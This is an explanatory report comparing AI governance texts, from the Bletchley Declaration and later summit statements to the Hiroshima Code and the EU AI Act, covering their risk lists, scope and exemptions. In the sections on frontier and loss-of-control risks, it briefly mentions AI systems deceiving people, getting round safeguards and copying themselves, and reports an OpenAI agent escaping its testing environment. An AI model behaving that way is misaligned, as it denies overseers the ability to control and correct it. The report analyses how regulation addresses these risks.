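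The ministers widened the scope, aiming to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" from both current and frontier systems, and asked developers to consider their use of energy and other resources. Both texts also treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, whereas safety had clearly come first at Bletchley.

On frontier AI, though, the ministers were more precise than the countries at Bletchley had been. They described two "severe risks":

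- a model could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- a model could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

These are testable versions of the two causes from Bletchley, misuse and loss of control. The first covers only non-state actors, so it excludes a government that uses AI in its own secret weapons programme. Cyberattacks and disinformation aren't among the severe risks listed, but the ministers wrote only that severe risks "could" take the two forms they named, so they didn't rule out others.

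They also planned to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", meaning before safeguards are added. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent would be over the threshold even if its filters block nearly every request, though the filters might still make it acceptable to release. The AI Act likewise classifies general-purpose models by their hazard before safeguards.

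Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to set their own risk thresholds, according to the UK government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that they included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, even though China's government had not joined the official texts.

### Paris and New Delhi turn to access and growth

The ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the Paris statement contains none. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. It praises the earlier summits for their work on safety, but the word "risk" occurs only once, about "information integrity". Of the three areas that had especially worried governments at Bletchley, only disinformation is left. Energy use, jobs, market concentration and the gap between countries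 with and without AI replace the other two.

China signed the declaration in Paris, but Britain and the United States refused. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain objected that the text gave too little "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't do enough on national security. The British minister Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

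Britain and the United States, which had done most to publicise frontier risks at Bletchley, gave different reasons for not signing the statement, and Downing Street denied following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell what in the text Britain disagreed with. But Britain's complaint about security is at least consistent with how much the statement had dropped.

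The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, given in full on the Embassy of India, Belgrade's page *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". One sentence appears to be a weaker version of a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration. The 2023 text said it was "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of "these potential risks", while the 2026 text says it "remains important" to deepen understanding of "the potential security aspects".

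| Declaration | Endorsed by | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United Kingdom, United States |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both been at Bletchley |

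The New Delhi total comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which counted endorsements up to 24 February. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all joined. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, had said in New Delhi that his country would "totally reject" global governance of AI, but the declaration is not binding. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal rules. The United States may also have signed because the text required so little of it.

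India and many other countries had good reason to shift the discussion away from frontier models. A country where few people can use AI may worry more about being left out than about a frontier model built on another continent. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the groups that sent more than 1,500 written submissions before a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, only governments ranked building up countries' capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

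Present harms did not receive more attention once frontier dangers had dropped from the agenda, as they should have if frontier dangers had been crowding them out. Both kinds of risk had lost attention to investment and access. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reported Amnesty International's complaint that governments in New Delhi had made no concrete commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance or automated welfare decisions. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes criticism that companies had captured the event and that civil society groups were physically kept out.

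Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was more forgiving. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build on them with binding ones, according to the Oman Observer's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*.

### The risks in the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley had promised to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and this part of their agenda has lasted. They commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The list of more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of the second edition's advisory panel includes China and the EU but not the United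 States.

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about, and use three categories that contain eight risks.

| Category | Risk | What they found in evidence from before December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but data on how common they are is poor |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments; real-world use isn't yet widespread |
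| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers couldn't rule out that their models would help novices |
| Malfunctions | Reliability | Systems invent facts and write faulty code; with agents, people have less chance to step in |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Systems weren't yet capable of it, but were improving in relevant skills |
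| Systemic risks | Labour market | No effect on overall employment, but some signs of lower demand for junior workers in jobs such as writing |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | Relying on AI can weaken critical thinking |

Malicious use matches the Declaration's first cause, intentional misuse. Malfunctions are broader than its second, unintended issues of control, because they include ordinary mistakes. The missed heart attack now clearly fits under malfunctions, and job losses fit under systemic risks.

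Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society, and note that the AI Act uses the term differently. They class help with a biological weapon as malicious use, while the EU Code of Practice treats it as a systemic risk. If many firms stopped hiring junior writers because chatbots had become good enough, that would be a systemic risk under Bengio and colleagues' definition. It might not be one under the Act, which requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models.

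The entry on loss of control has become outdated fastest. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 wouldn't meet that definition if its developer could still stop it. But after the escape, the statement that systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control is less reassuring than it was in February.

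The second edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues left these out to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and cited the Bletchley Declaration's "particular safety risks" to explain this choice. They left the broader concerns to others, including a new UN scientific panel. The distinction governments drew in 2023 between frontier risks and broader ones thus influenced what scientists reviewed for them in 2026.

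The UN panel has taken up some of what they left out. The 40-member panel presented its first report in July 2026, covering seven areas, including human rights, the environment and child safety. The New Delhi declaration had not mentioned the panel, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) took the omission as a sign that international efforts were drifting apart.

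Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the opposite trend in the science. They thought international forums were converging on the same risks, partly because both reports cover job losses, biological threats, human autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. This overlap is weaker evidence of convergence than it would be if the reports came from independent groups, since Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the panel that wrote the other.

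## Why do the three lists of dangers overlap, and what does each leave out?

The Hiroshima Code, the Bletchley Declaration and the AI Act reuse one another's wording, so their agreement isn't independent. Much of what they share goes back to promises that seven American companies made in July 2023, before any of the three was finished.

### From company promises to EU law

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to red-team their new models and to "give significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the effects of connecting AI to tools and physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The testing covered only generative models more powerful than any released at the time.

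The companies were already working on some of these subjects. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that researchers had tested whether GPT-4 could set up a language model on a new server and help someone buy substitutes for dangerous chemicals. The list was voluntary, so it presumably included only tests the companies were willing to run.

The American government wanted other countries to take up the promises. It had consulted 20 governments about them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The 20 included the six other G7 countries, and 18 of the 20 later attended the Bletchley summit.

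In October the G7 circulated its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, which had no list of dangers but said a code of conduct would follow. That code, the Hiroshima Code, included a list. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the Code as building on the White House commitments, and a comparison of the two texts supports this.

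The G7 had also done its own analysis of the risks of generative AI. Hogan Lovells' *G7 releases guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct* gives the top five as disinformation and manipulation, infringement of intellectual property, threats to privacy, bias, and risks to safety. These don't include weapons, hacking or self-replication, unless "safety" covers them. The Code's list starts with those American priorities and adds disinformation and privacy further down. It omits intellectual property, which the Code mentions elsewhere.

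The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction written for participants before the event, limited the summit's focus to misuse and loss of control. The Bletchley Declaration attributes frontier risk to the same two causes.

The EU wrote its list last. On 28 November 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) defined systemic risk as potential serious damage to products, capital, services and society, and gave national security, public policy and public health as examples. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating draft from 6 December, contained a new definition and a long recital with nearly the whole Hiroshima list. Negotiators reached a political agreement two days later. The list therefore seems to have entered the AI Act in about a week, at the end of hurried talks.

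That text became Recital 110, which refers to "international approaches" as a source without naming any. The December draft reads "international approaches such have so far identified", and the stray "such" may be left over from a "such as" followed by names. The EU was involved in both likely sources. It was represented at Bletchley, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had subscribed to the G7 statement, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023).

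### The borrowed phrases

| Subject | White House commitments | Hiroshima Code | Bletchley Declaration | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | Concern about "biotechnology" | "development, design acquisition, or use" (Recital 110) |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves" | "making copies of themselves", or training other models | Not mentioned | As in the Hiroshima Code (Recital 110) |
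| Control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "relating to alignment with human intent" | "relating to alignment with human intent" (Recital 110) |
| Chain reaction | Not mentioned | "up to an entire city" | Not mentioned | "up to an entire city" (Recital 110) |
| Models of most concern | "more powerful than any currently released models" | "the most advanced AI systems" | Models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced | Capabilities that "match or exceed" the most advanced (Article 3(64)) |

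The G7 dropped a comma when it copied the phrase about weapons from the White House text, leaving "design acquisition", and the EU repeated the mistake. Both the G7 and EU texts also apparently omit an "of" in "an entire domain activity". These shared errors mean that EU negotiators almost certainly worked from the Hiroshima Code rather than directly from the White House text.

The last row may matter most, because that phrase is in an article of the AI Act and is therefore binding. The British introduction already used "match or exceed" and said that its definition built on those of companies and civil society groups. Four weeks after Bletchley, the EU's draft definition of high-impact capabilities used the same three words. The timing makes Bletchley the most likely source, though the EU could have taken them from elsewhere.

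Negotiators partly copied the three lists from one another, so the lists are not independent sources and are only weak evidence that a danger such as self-replication is among the worst that AI poses. The lists are better evidence that governments could accept them, since each group of negotiators was free to cut items and add its own. The G7 added nuclear risks, disinformation and chain reactions, while the countries at Bletchley didn't mention self-replication.

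### What changed on the way

The G7's remark that hacking skills can have "useful defensive applications" came from the White House commitments. EU negotiators left it out of the recital.

The omission doesn't make the capability unlawful, because the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, not to remove every capability that could cause one. But a developer that wants to keep the capability can quote the Hiroshima Code in support, and can't quote Recital 110. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly restores the point. Its signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce a risk while keeping beneficial capabilities, and the factors they consider include the balance between attack and defence. The chapter's example of a beneficial capability comes from biomedicine, so a provider would have to argue by analogy to justify keeping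 a hacking capability.

The wording about control also became narrower for a while. Before the summit, the UK government wrote of systems that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions". The Declaration mentions only "human intent", perhaps because 28 countries would have found it hard to agree on whose values to use. An AI agent asked to fill a landlord's flats with reliable tenants might quietly drop every applicant with a disability. If the landlord is pleased with the result, the agent has followed his intent but violated values that most people hold. Recital 110 of the AI Act kept the Declaration's wording, but under the EU Code of Practice, loss of control can arise from misalignment with "human intent or values".

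The G7 gave harm to privacy as an example of a threat to democratic values and human rights. The European Commission's text of the AI Act recital instead has "harming privacy with threats to democratic values and human rights", which could mean that a privacy breach counts only if it comes with such a threat. If a model repeated one patient's medical records to a stranger, a provider might argue that the breach didn't count because democracy wasn't in danger. The argument probably wouldn't succeed, since privacy is itself a fundamental right in EU law.

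### From a test topic to a legal duty

The same words, such as self-replication, now have much more legal force than they had in July 2023. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to test their future models for self-replication. If a company skipped the test, it broke a promise, but outsiders might never have found out. Under the Hiroshima Code, a company could also decide that the test wasn't "appropriate".

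A recital doesn't bind anyone on its own, but authorities and courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which Article 3(65) defines to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm. If a provider never checked whether its model could copy itself, and the model then did so and caused damage across the EU, the provider could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it, because the legislators had named that risk in a recital.

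The EU Code of Practice turns self-replication from a topic for voluntary testing into something signatories must examine, because it places it under loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code cites Recital 110 among the legal texts behind the duty to identify risks, and says that the choice of the four risks took "international approaches" into account. A provider that neglects its duties under Article 55 can be fined.

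The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In the EU, that arguably happened in August 2025, when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, presumably meaning American ones.

The list fits its new use imperfectly because it began as a plan for testing models. A red team can test a model for bias without asking whether weaker models are biased too, but a court applying Article 3(65) has to ask. The same problem affects other risks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political agreement, pointed out that researchers had already found, in smaller models, most of the risks that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

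### Which harms each instrument mentions

In the table below, "named" means the text explicitly mentions the harm or a duty to prevent it. "Implied" means a reader has to infer it from broader wording. The paragraph numbers for the Bletchley Declaration follow the text published by the UK Government.

| Harm | Hiroshima Code | Bletchley Declaration | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Named: Action 1 | Implied: "biotechnology", paragraph 4 | Named: Recital 110 |
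| Cyberattacks | Named: Action 1 | Named: paragraph 4 | Named: Recital 110 |
| Loss of control | Implied: self-replication, Action 1 | Named: paragraph 4 | Named: Recital 110 |
| Physical safety | Named: Action 1 | Implied: "safety", paragraph 3 | Named: Article 6, Recital 110 |
| Bias | Named: Actions 1, 3, 8 and 11 | Named: paragraph 3 | Named: Article 10, Recital 110 |
| Privacy | Named: Actions 1, 3, 5, 8 and 11 | Named: paragraph 3 | Named: Recital 110 |
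| Disinformation | Named: Actions 1 and 8 | Named: paragraph 4 | Named: Recital 110 |
| Intellectual property | Named: Actions 4, 8 and 11 | Absent | Named: Article 53 |
| Environment | Named: Action 8 | Absent | Named: Article 1, Annex XI |
| Job losses | Absent | Absent | Implied at most: "economic security", Recital 110 |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent, but named in the EU Code of Practice, Appendix 1.1 |

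All three instruments at least imply the first seven harms in the table: the four most closely tied to advanced models (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and accidents with physical systems), plus bias, privacy and disinformation. But instruments with a tick for the same harm can differ greatly in how much they do about it. For example, the Bletchley agenda left bias out, while the AI Act has binding rules on bias in the data behind high-risk systems.

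Agreement breaks down over the economic and environmental harms in the last four rows. One likely reason is that the list began as a plan for testing a single model before release. A red team can find out in a few weeks whether a model explains how to make a poison, but not whether thousands of employers will use it to replace their clerks or whether its owner will control a market. Those harms depend on decisions that many people make over years.

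That doesn't explain the gap on intellectual property, since a tester can easily ask a model to recite a novel. The G7 seem to have retreated on this issue. The *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* said organisations "should commit" to safeguards for copyrighted material, while the final Code says they "are encouraged" to have them. The EU could be firmer because it already had a 2019 directive that lets authors and publishers refuse to have their works mined for data. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such refusals, however dangerous the model is.

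The EU negotiations somewhat weakened the AI Act's environmental provisions. The draft of 6 December would have required providers of models with systemic risk to track and report their energy consumption. The next day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that energy reporting would apply to all models. In the final Act, energy use is part of the technical documentation that the AI Office can request, but a town worried about a new data centre has no right to see it.

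All three lists leave out job losses. The British introduction mentioned "mass automation", misinformation and bias, but described existing international processes, including the G7's, and national governments as better placed to deal with them. The Hiroshima Code covers misinformation and bias, but its only provision on work is that students and workers should get training so they can benefit from AI. The AI Act regulates software used to hire, monitor or dismiss people, which protects workers from unfair decisions but not from losing their jobs to automation.

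Concentration of power is in none of the three texts. If most of a country's hospitals, banks and ministries ran on one company's model, that company could raise its prices or change what the model refuses to do, and its customers would have little choice but to accept. The EU Code of Practice lists concentration of power among the examples that signatories draw on when they look for further systemic risks, along with public mental health and "non-human welfare". But each provider does this search itself, so the company best placed to notice the danger would have to describe its own success as a risk.

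## Which AI systems and organisations fall outside each instrument?

Governments can name a danger and still leave out some of the systems that cause it. For example, Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions cyberattacks, but the Act doesn't apply to software that an army uses only to attack enemy networks. Whether an instrument applies depends on what kind of AI it covers, who has duties under it, and when and where those duties apply.

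| | AI Act | Hiroshima Code | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Practices (for bans), products and uses (for high-risk systems), capability and reach (for models) | "The most advanced AI systems" | Mainly frontier AI |
| Who | Providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some manufacturers | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Governments, which encourage developers to act |
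| When | Mostly from sale or first use; for the most capable models, from the start of training | The whole life cycle | The whole life cycle |
| Where | The EU, and foreign companies whose AI or its output people use there | Anywhere | The countries that endorsed it |

The Hiroshima principles and the Bletchley Declaration concentrate on the most advanced AI, which leaves out most other AI without a list of exclusions. A crude program that wrongly stops thousands of families' benefits falls largely outside both texts because it is nowhere near the frontier. The EU AI Act instead defines an AI system very broadly, and Article 2 then excludes particular purposes, activities and users.

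### Powerful models with one skill

The AI Act's rules on models apply only to general-purpose ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. The deciding factor is whether it can do many different things, so a model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather falls outside the rules, even if its training took ten times that much computation.

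A model trained only to break ciphers would not be a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, and codebreaking as such is not a use listed in Annex III, so for civilian use the model would probably fall in the Act's minimal-risk tier. The Bletchley Declaration, which is not binding, has a wider scope for this kind of AI because it covers narrow systems that could cause harm and are as capable as the most advanced models.

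### Companies outside the EU

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and to anyone in the EU who uses one professionally. Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. If a firm in Bangalore runs a credit-scoring system on its own servers in India and emails the scores to a bank in Milan, the Act applies because the bank uses the scores in Italy.

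The same rule leaves out some EU residents. If an engineer in Lyon applies for a job in Texas and the employer's software ranks her last, the employer uses that ranking in Texas. The Act also applies to "affected persons" in the EU, but that probably doesn't give the employer a deployer's duties towards her.

Model developers can try to stay outside EU law by excluding distribution and use of their models in the EU. Under the guidelines, they must do this "in a clear and unequivocal way". If a Korean developer does so and a Spanish firm still builds the model into a product for the Spanish market, the Commission would treat the Spanish firm as the model's provider. The Spanish firm would then have to document how the Korean developer trained the model, which it may be unable to do. Without the exclusion, the Korean developer would be the provider, even if it had handed over the model in Seoul.

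A smaller exemption covers foreign public authorities and international organisations that cooperate with European police or courts under an agreement, but only if they adequately safeguard people's rights.

### Private users and researchers

Under the EU AI Act, people who use AI for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers. This exemption probably covers a mother who asks a chatbot to rank five applicants for a babysitting job, even though she is doing roughly what a recruitment department does, with the same chance of unfairness to the applicants. The chatbot's provider still has its own duties.

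The EU AI Act has two exemptions for researchers. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models that an organisation builds and uses solely for scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gives the example of a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built it to study how brain, body and environment produce behaviour.

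Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore test a recruitment tool on last year's applications without meeting the Act's requirements. Testing it on current applicants counts as testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

### Open-source releases

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or have transparency duties. The exemption therefore covers only systems that would have few duties under the Act anyway. A free, open-source tool for sorting CVs, for example, is still high-risk and is not exempt.

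The exemption matters more for general-purpose models. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

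Many models that people call "open" wouldn't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The licence has to let everyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, so it can't ban commercial use or require companies with many users to ask for a separate licence. Developers also can't charge for access or offer the model only on a website that carries advertising. They can sell optional services, and they can forbid some dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

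The Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open models help research and that publishing a model's parameters, architecture and instructions already makes it transparent. These are reasonable arguments for reducing paperwork, but they don't show that open models are safer. Publishing the parameters doesn't reveal how carefully the developer tested the model, and it lets anyone remove the safeguards.

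### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a German firm sells software that scores and ranks job applicants. The software runs on an American company's general-purpose model, and a hotel chain in Vienna uses it to hire cleaners. Each of the three has different duties under the EU AI Act. The American company is the provider of the model. The German firm is the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III lists software for selecting job applicants. The hotel chain is the deployer.

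The hotel chain probably can't avoid the EU AI Act's employment provisions by hiring the cleaners as freelancers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines read "employment" broadly enough to include work without a formal employment contract. If the chain had written the software itself, it would be the provider as well as the deployer, because supplying a system for one's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service.

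The German firm could also become responsible for the model if it changed it enough. The Commission's rough test is whether the change takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Take a model with 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needed about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 9 × 10²³. If the firm trains the model further on 500 million tokens of CVs and job advertisements, the usual shortcut gives

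6 × 30 billion × 500 million = 9 × 10¹⁹

or one ten-thousandth of the amount that would make it the provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the line today. Customising a model in the ordinary way therefore leaves the duties for the model with its original developer.

This division works only if the companies share information. The German firm has to deal with bias in its tool, so it needs to know something about the model's training data and limitations. The American company must provide documentation, and the German firm can complain to the AI Office if it doesn't. But if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, its developer doesn't have to provide that documentation. The German firm's duties stay the same, so it may have to test the model to learn what another developer would have had to tell it.

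Under the Hiroshima Code, the American company should test its model for discrimination if the model is among the most advanced. Only the later principles for all AI actors cover the German firm and the hotel chain. The countries at Bletchley mentioned employment among the areas where people already encounter AI, but did not ask any of these companies to act on it.

### An unreleased model that finds flaws in cryptography

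On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They have not disclosed their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

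It is hard to tell whether the AI Act covers these models, because the companies had no customers for them. The answer depends on three things the two companies have not disclosed: where the researchers worked, whether staff also used the models for other tasks, and whether the companies intend to sell the models in Europe.

The narrow reading starts from the wording of Article 2, which covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems but mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Putting into service includes a company's own use, while placing on the market normally means supplying others, so lawmakers seem to have left out models that stay in-house. The definition in Article 3 also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) excludes testing. On this reading, the Act didn't apply when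 the researchers found the flaws.

The wider reading relies on Recital 97, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*. Under that recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model on its own can do very little. To look for flaws in a cipher over days or weeks, it would need a way to run code, store results and receive instructions, and those additions arguably make it a system. The European Commission similarly expects that AI agents will usually count as systems because they have some form of interface.

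Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover all internal use, which would leave little difference between the Act's two terms. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly concludes that most general-purpose models in regular use inside a company would come under the Act by this route. Pistillo also points out that, oddly, the narrow reading could bring a company's internal use of a simple system under the Act but not its use of a far more capable model.

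But a recital can't override an article. Pistillo uses that principle elsewhere in the same memorandum to reject a generous reading of the research exemption based on another recital. A company could use it against Recital 97. The counterargument would be that Recital 97 only explains what "placed on the market" means, which recitals may do. The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide.

### What counts as purely internal use

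Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models if it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

"Always" could mean that the exception is never available for the most capable models, or only that these models have extra duties once they are on the market, in which case the exception still applies. The first interpretation gives the word more effect and suits the purpose of the rules, since a dangerous capability doesn't become harmless because only employees can use it. However, the recital then returns to the exclusion for models in research and development before release, which limits "always" even under the first interpretation.

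The Commission's guidelines take a middle position. Their examples of placing on the market include using a model for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Applied to an unreleased model with systemic risk, the texts give roughly these results:

| How the developer uses the model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Staff in California test it for dangerous skills and do nothing else with it | Probably not, unless the developer is preparing it for the EU market |
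| Engineers in Paris use it every day to write the code of a chatbot on sale in the EU | Probably yes, because the work is essential to a product |
| Engineers in California use it for the same work | Disputed, because it is unclear whether the use itself has to take place in the EU |
| Researchers in Paris use it only to study ciphers | Disputed, because it may count as scientific research |

The third row could matter a great deal for American developers, because Article 2 can also reach them when someone uses their system's output in the EU. If the Californian model writes a report on a cipher and a colleague in Dublin uses the report, the system that produced it may come under the Act. The rule refers only to systems, though, so reaching the model inside would again depend on Recital 97.

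### Is codebreaking scientific research?

The exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act depends on what the developer made the model for, as well as on whether the work is scientific research. Looking for flaws in ciphers is an established branch of science and, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. But a company that trains a general-purpose model to sell it, and also uses it to study ciphers, hasn't developed it for the "sole purpose" of research.

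The recitals contrast scientific research with "product-oriented" research but define neither. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while testing a production process in a pilot plant counts as product research. In AI, the closest equivalent to scientific research would be training small models to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Work on using chips more efficiently would be closer to the pilot plant.

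Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, including applied and privately funded work. Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems or AI models", so a company might build a specialised cryptography system around an ordinary commercial model and claim the exemption for the system alone. On balance, the exemption looks too narrow to cover a developer's main models, but nobody has tested it in court.

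### What developers must do before release

If the developer does plan to sell the model in the EU, its duties start before release. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and treats every later version by the same provider as the same model. The provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout that life. It should estimate the training computation in advance, so its duty to notify the Commission can arise before the run begins.

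This is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release from the Act. One possible reading is that a company has duties from the start for a model it will release on the EU market, and none for a model that never gets there. But a company may not know whether it will release a model there, or may not want to decide. OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its public release, according to Pistillo. During such a period, the model is equally dangerous whether or not a release is scheduled.

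The EU Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, is more specific about this period. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories need a written safety framework before release, with risk categories, triggers for testing and named responsibilities. They should develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also report to the AI Office how they have used the model, including any use in developing or testing other models.

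Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory of the code must assess. For these models, that would include assessing how much they help an attacker who couldn't have found the flaws alone, and what would happen if someone stole the models. A thief who copied the model might be able to repeat the discovery without seeing the companies' notes. The code is meant to produce measures like the tighter security that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. But it applies only to models that already fall under the Act, so signing it doesn't settle whether these models do.

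Even if they do, the companies may not have had to report the discovery to the AI Office as a serious incident. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include serious security breaches involving the model, such as cyberattacks or the model copying its own parameters externally, and malfunctions that lead to deaths, serious damage or major disruption. Finding a flaw that nobody has exploited is probably neither. In their statement, the companies mention reporting only to the US government.

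The two voluntary texts fit this case much better. The G7's Hiroshima Code calls on developers to look for offensive cyber capabilities both before and after release, and it applies regardless of release date. A model that finds new weaknesses in widely used cryptography is also plainly frontier AI in the Bletchley sense, and cybersecurity was one of the areas that especially concerned the governments there. But neither text gives a European authority the right to demand the test results.

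### A military system that recognises targets

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so if a private company sells an army a drone camera that picks out tanks, it covers both the company and the army. It also applies if an ally runs the camera's software outside the EU and sends only the tanks' coordinates to a European army.

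If a company sells the same camera to an army and to a mountain rescue service that looks for lost walkers, the EU AI Act can apply to the rescue service's purchase but not to the army's use. National security is harder to separate from policing. The Act doesn't cover an intelligence service that uses face recognition to look for a foreign spy, but it does cover police who use the same software to look for a burglar. A government that wants to avoid the Act's requirements therefore has a reason to describe police work as national security.

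The EU AI Act's military exclusion mentions AI systems but not models. If an army's software runs on a general-purpose model that is also on sale to the public, the developer keeps its duties for that model. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a general-purpose model that a company makes only for an army.

The Act leaves out military target recognition because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. International humanitarian law still binds their armies, but it has no equivalent of the Act's risk management file or outside assessor. A targeting system that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier could kill dozens of children, which is more severe than almost any harm from the systems listed in Annex III. The Act's tiers rank only the AI that the EU has chosen to regulate under this law, so a system's absence from them doesn't show that its risk is low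 or that the EU considers it safe.

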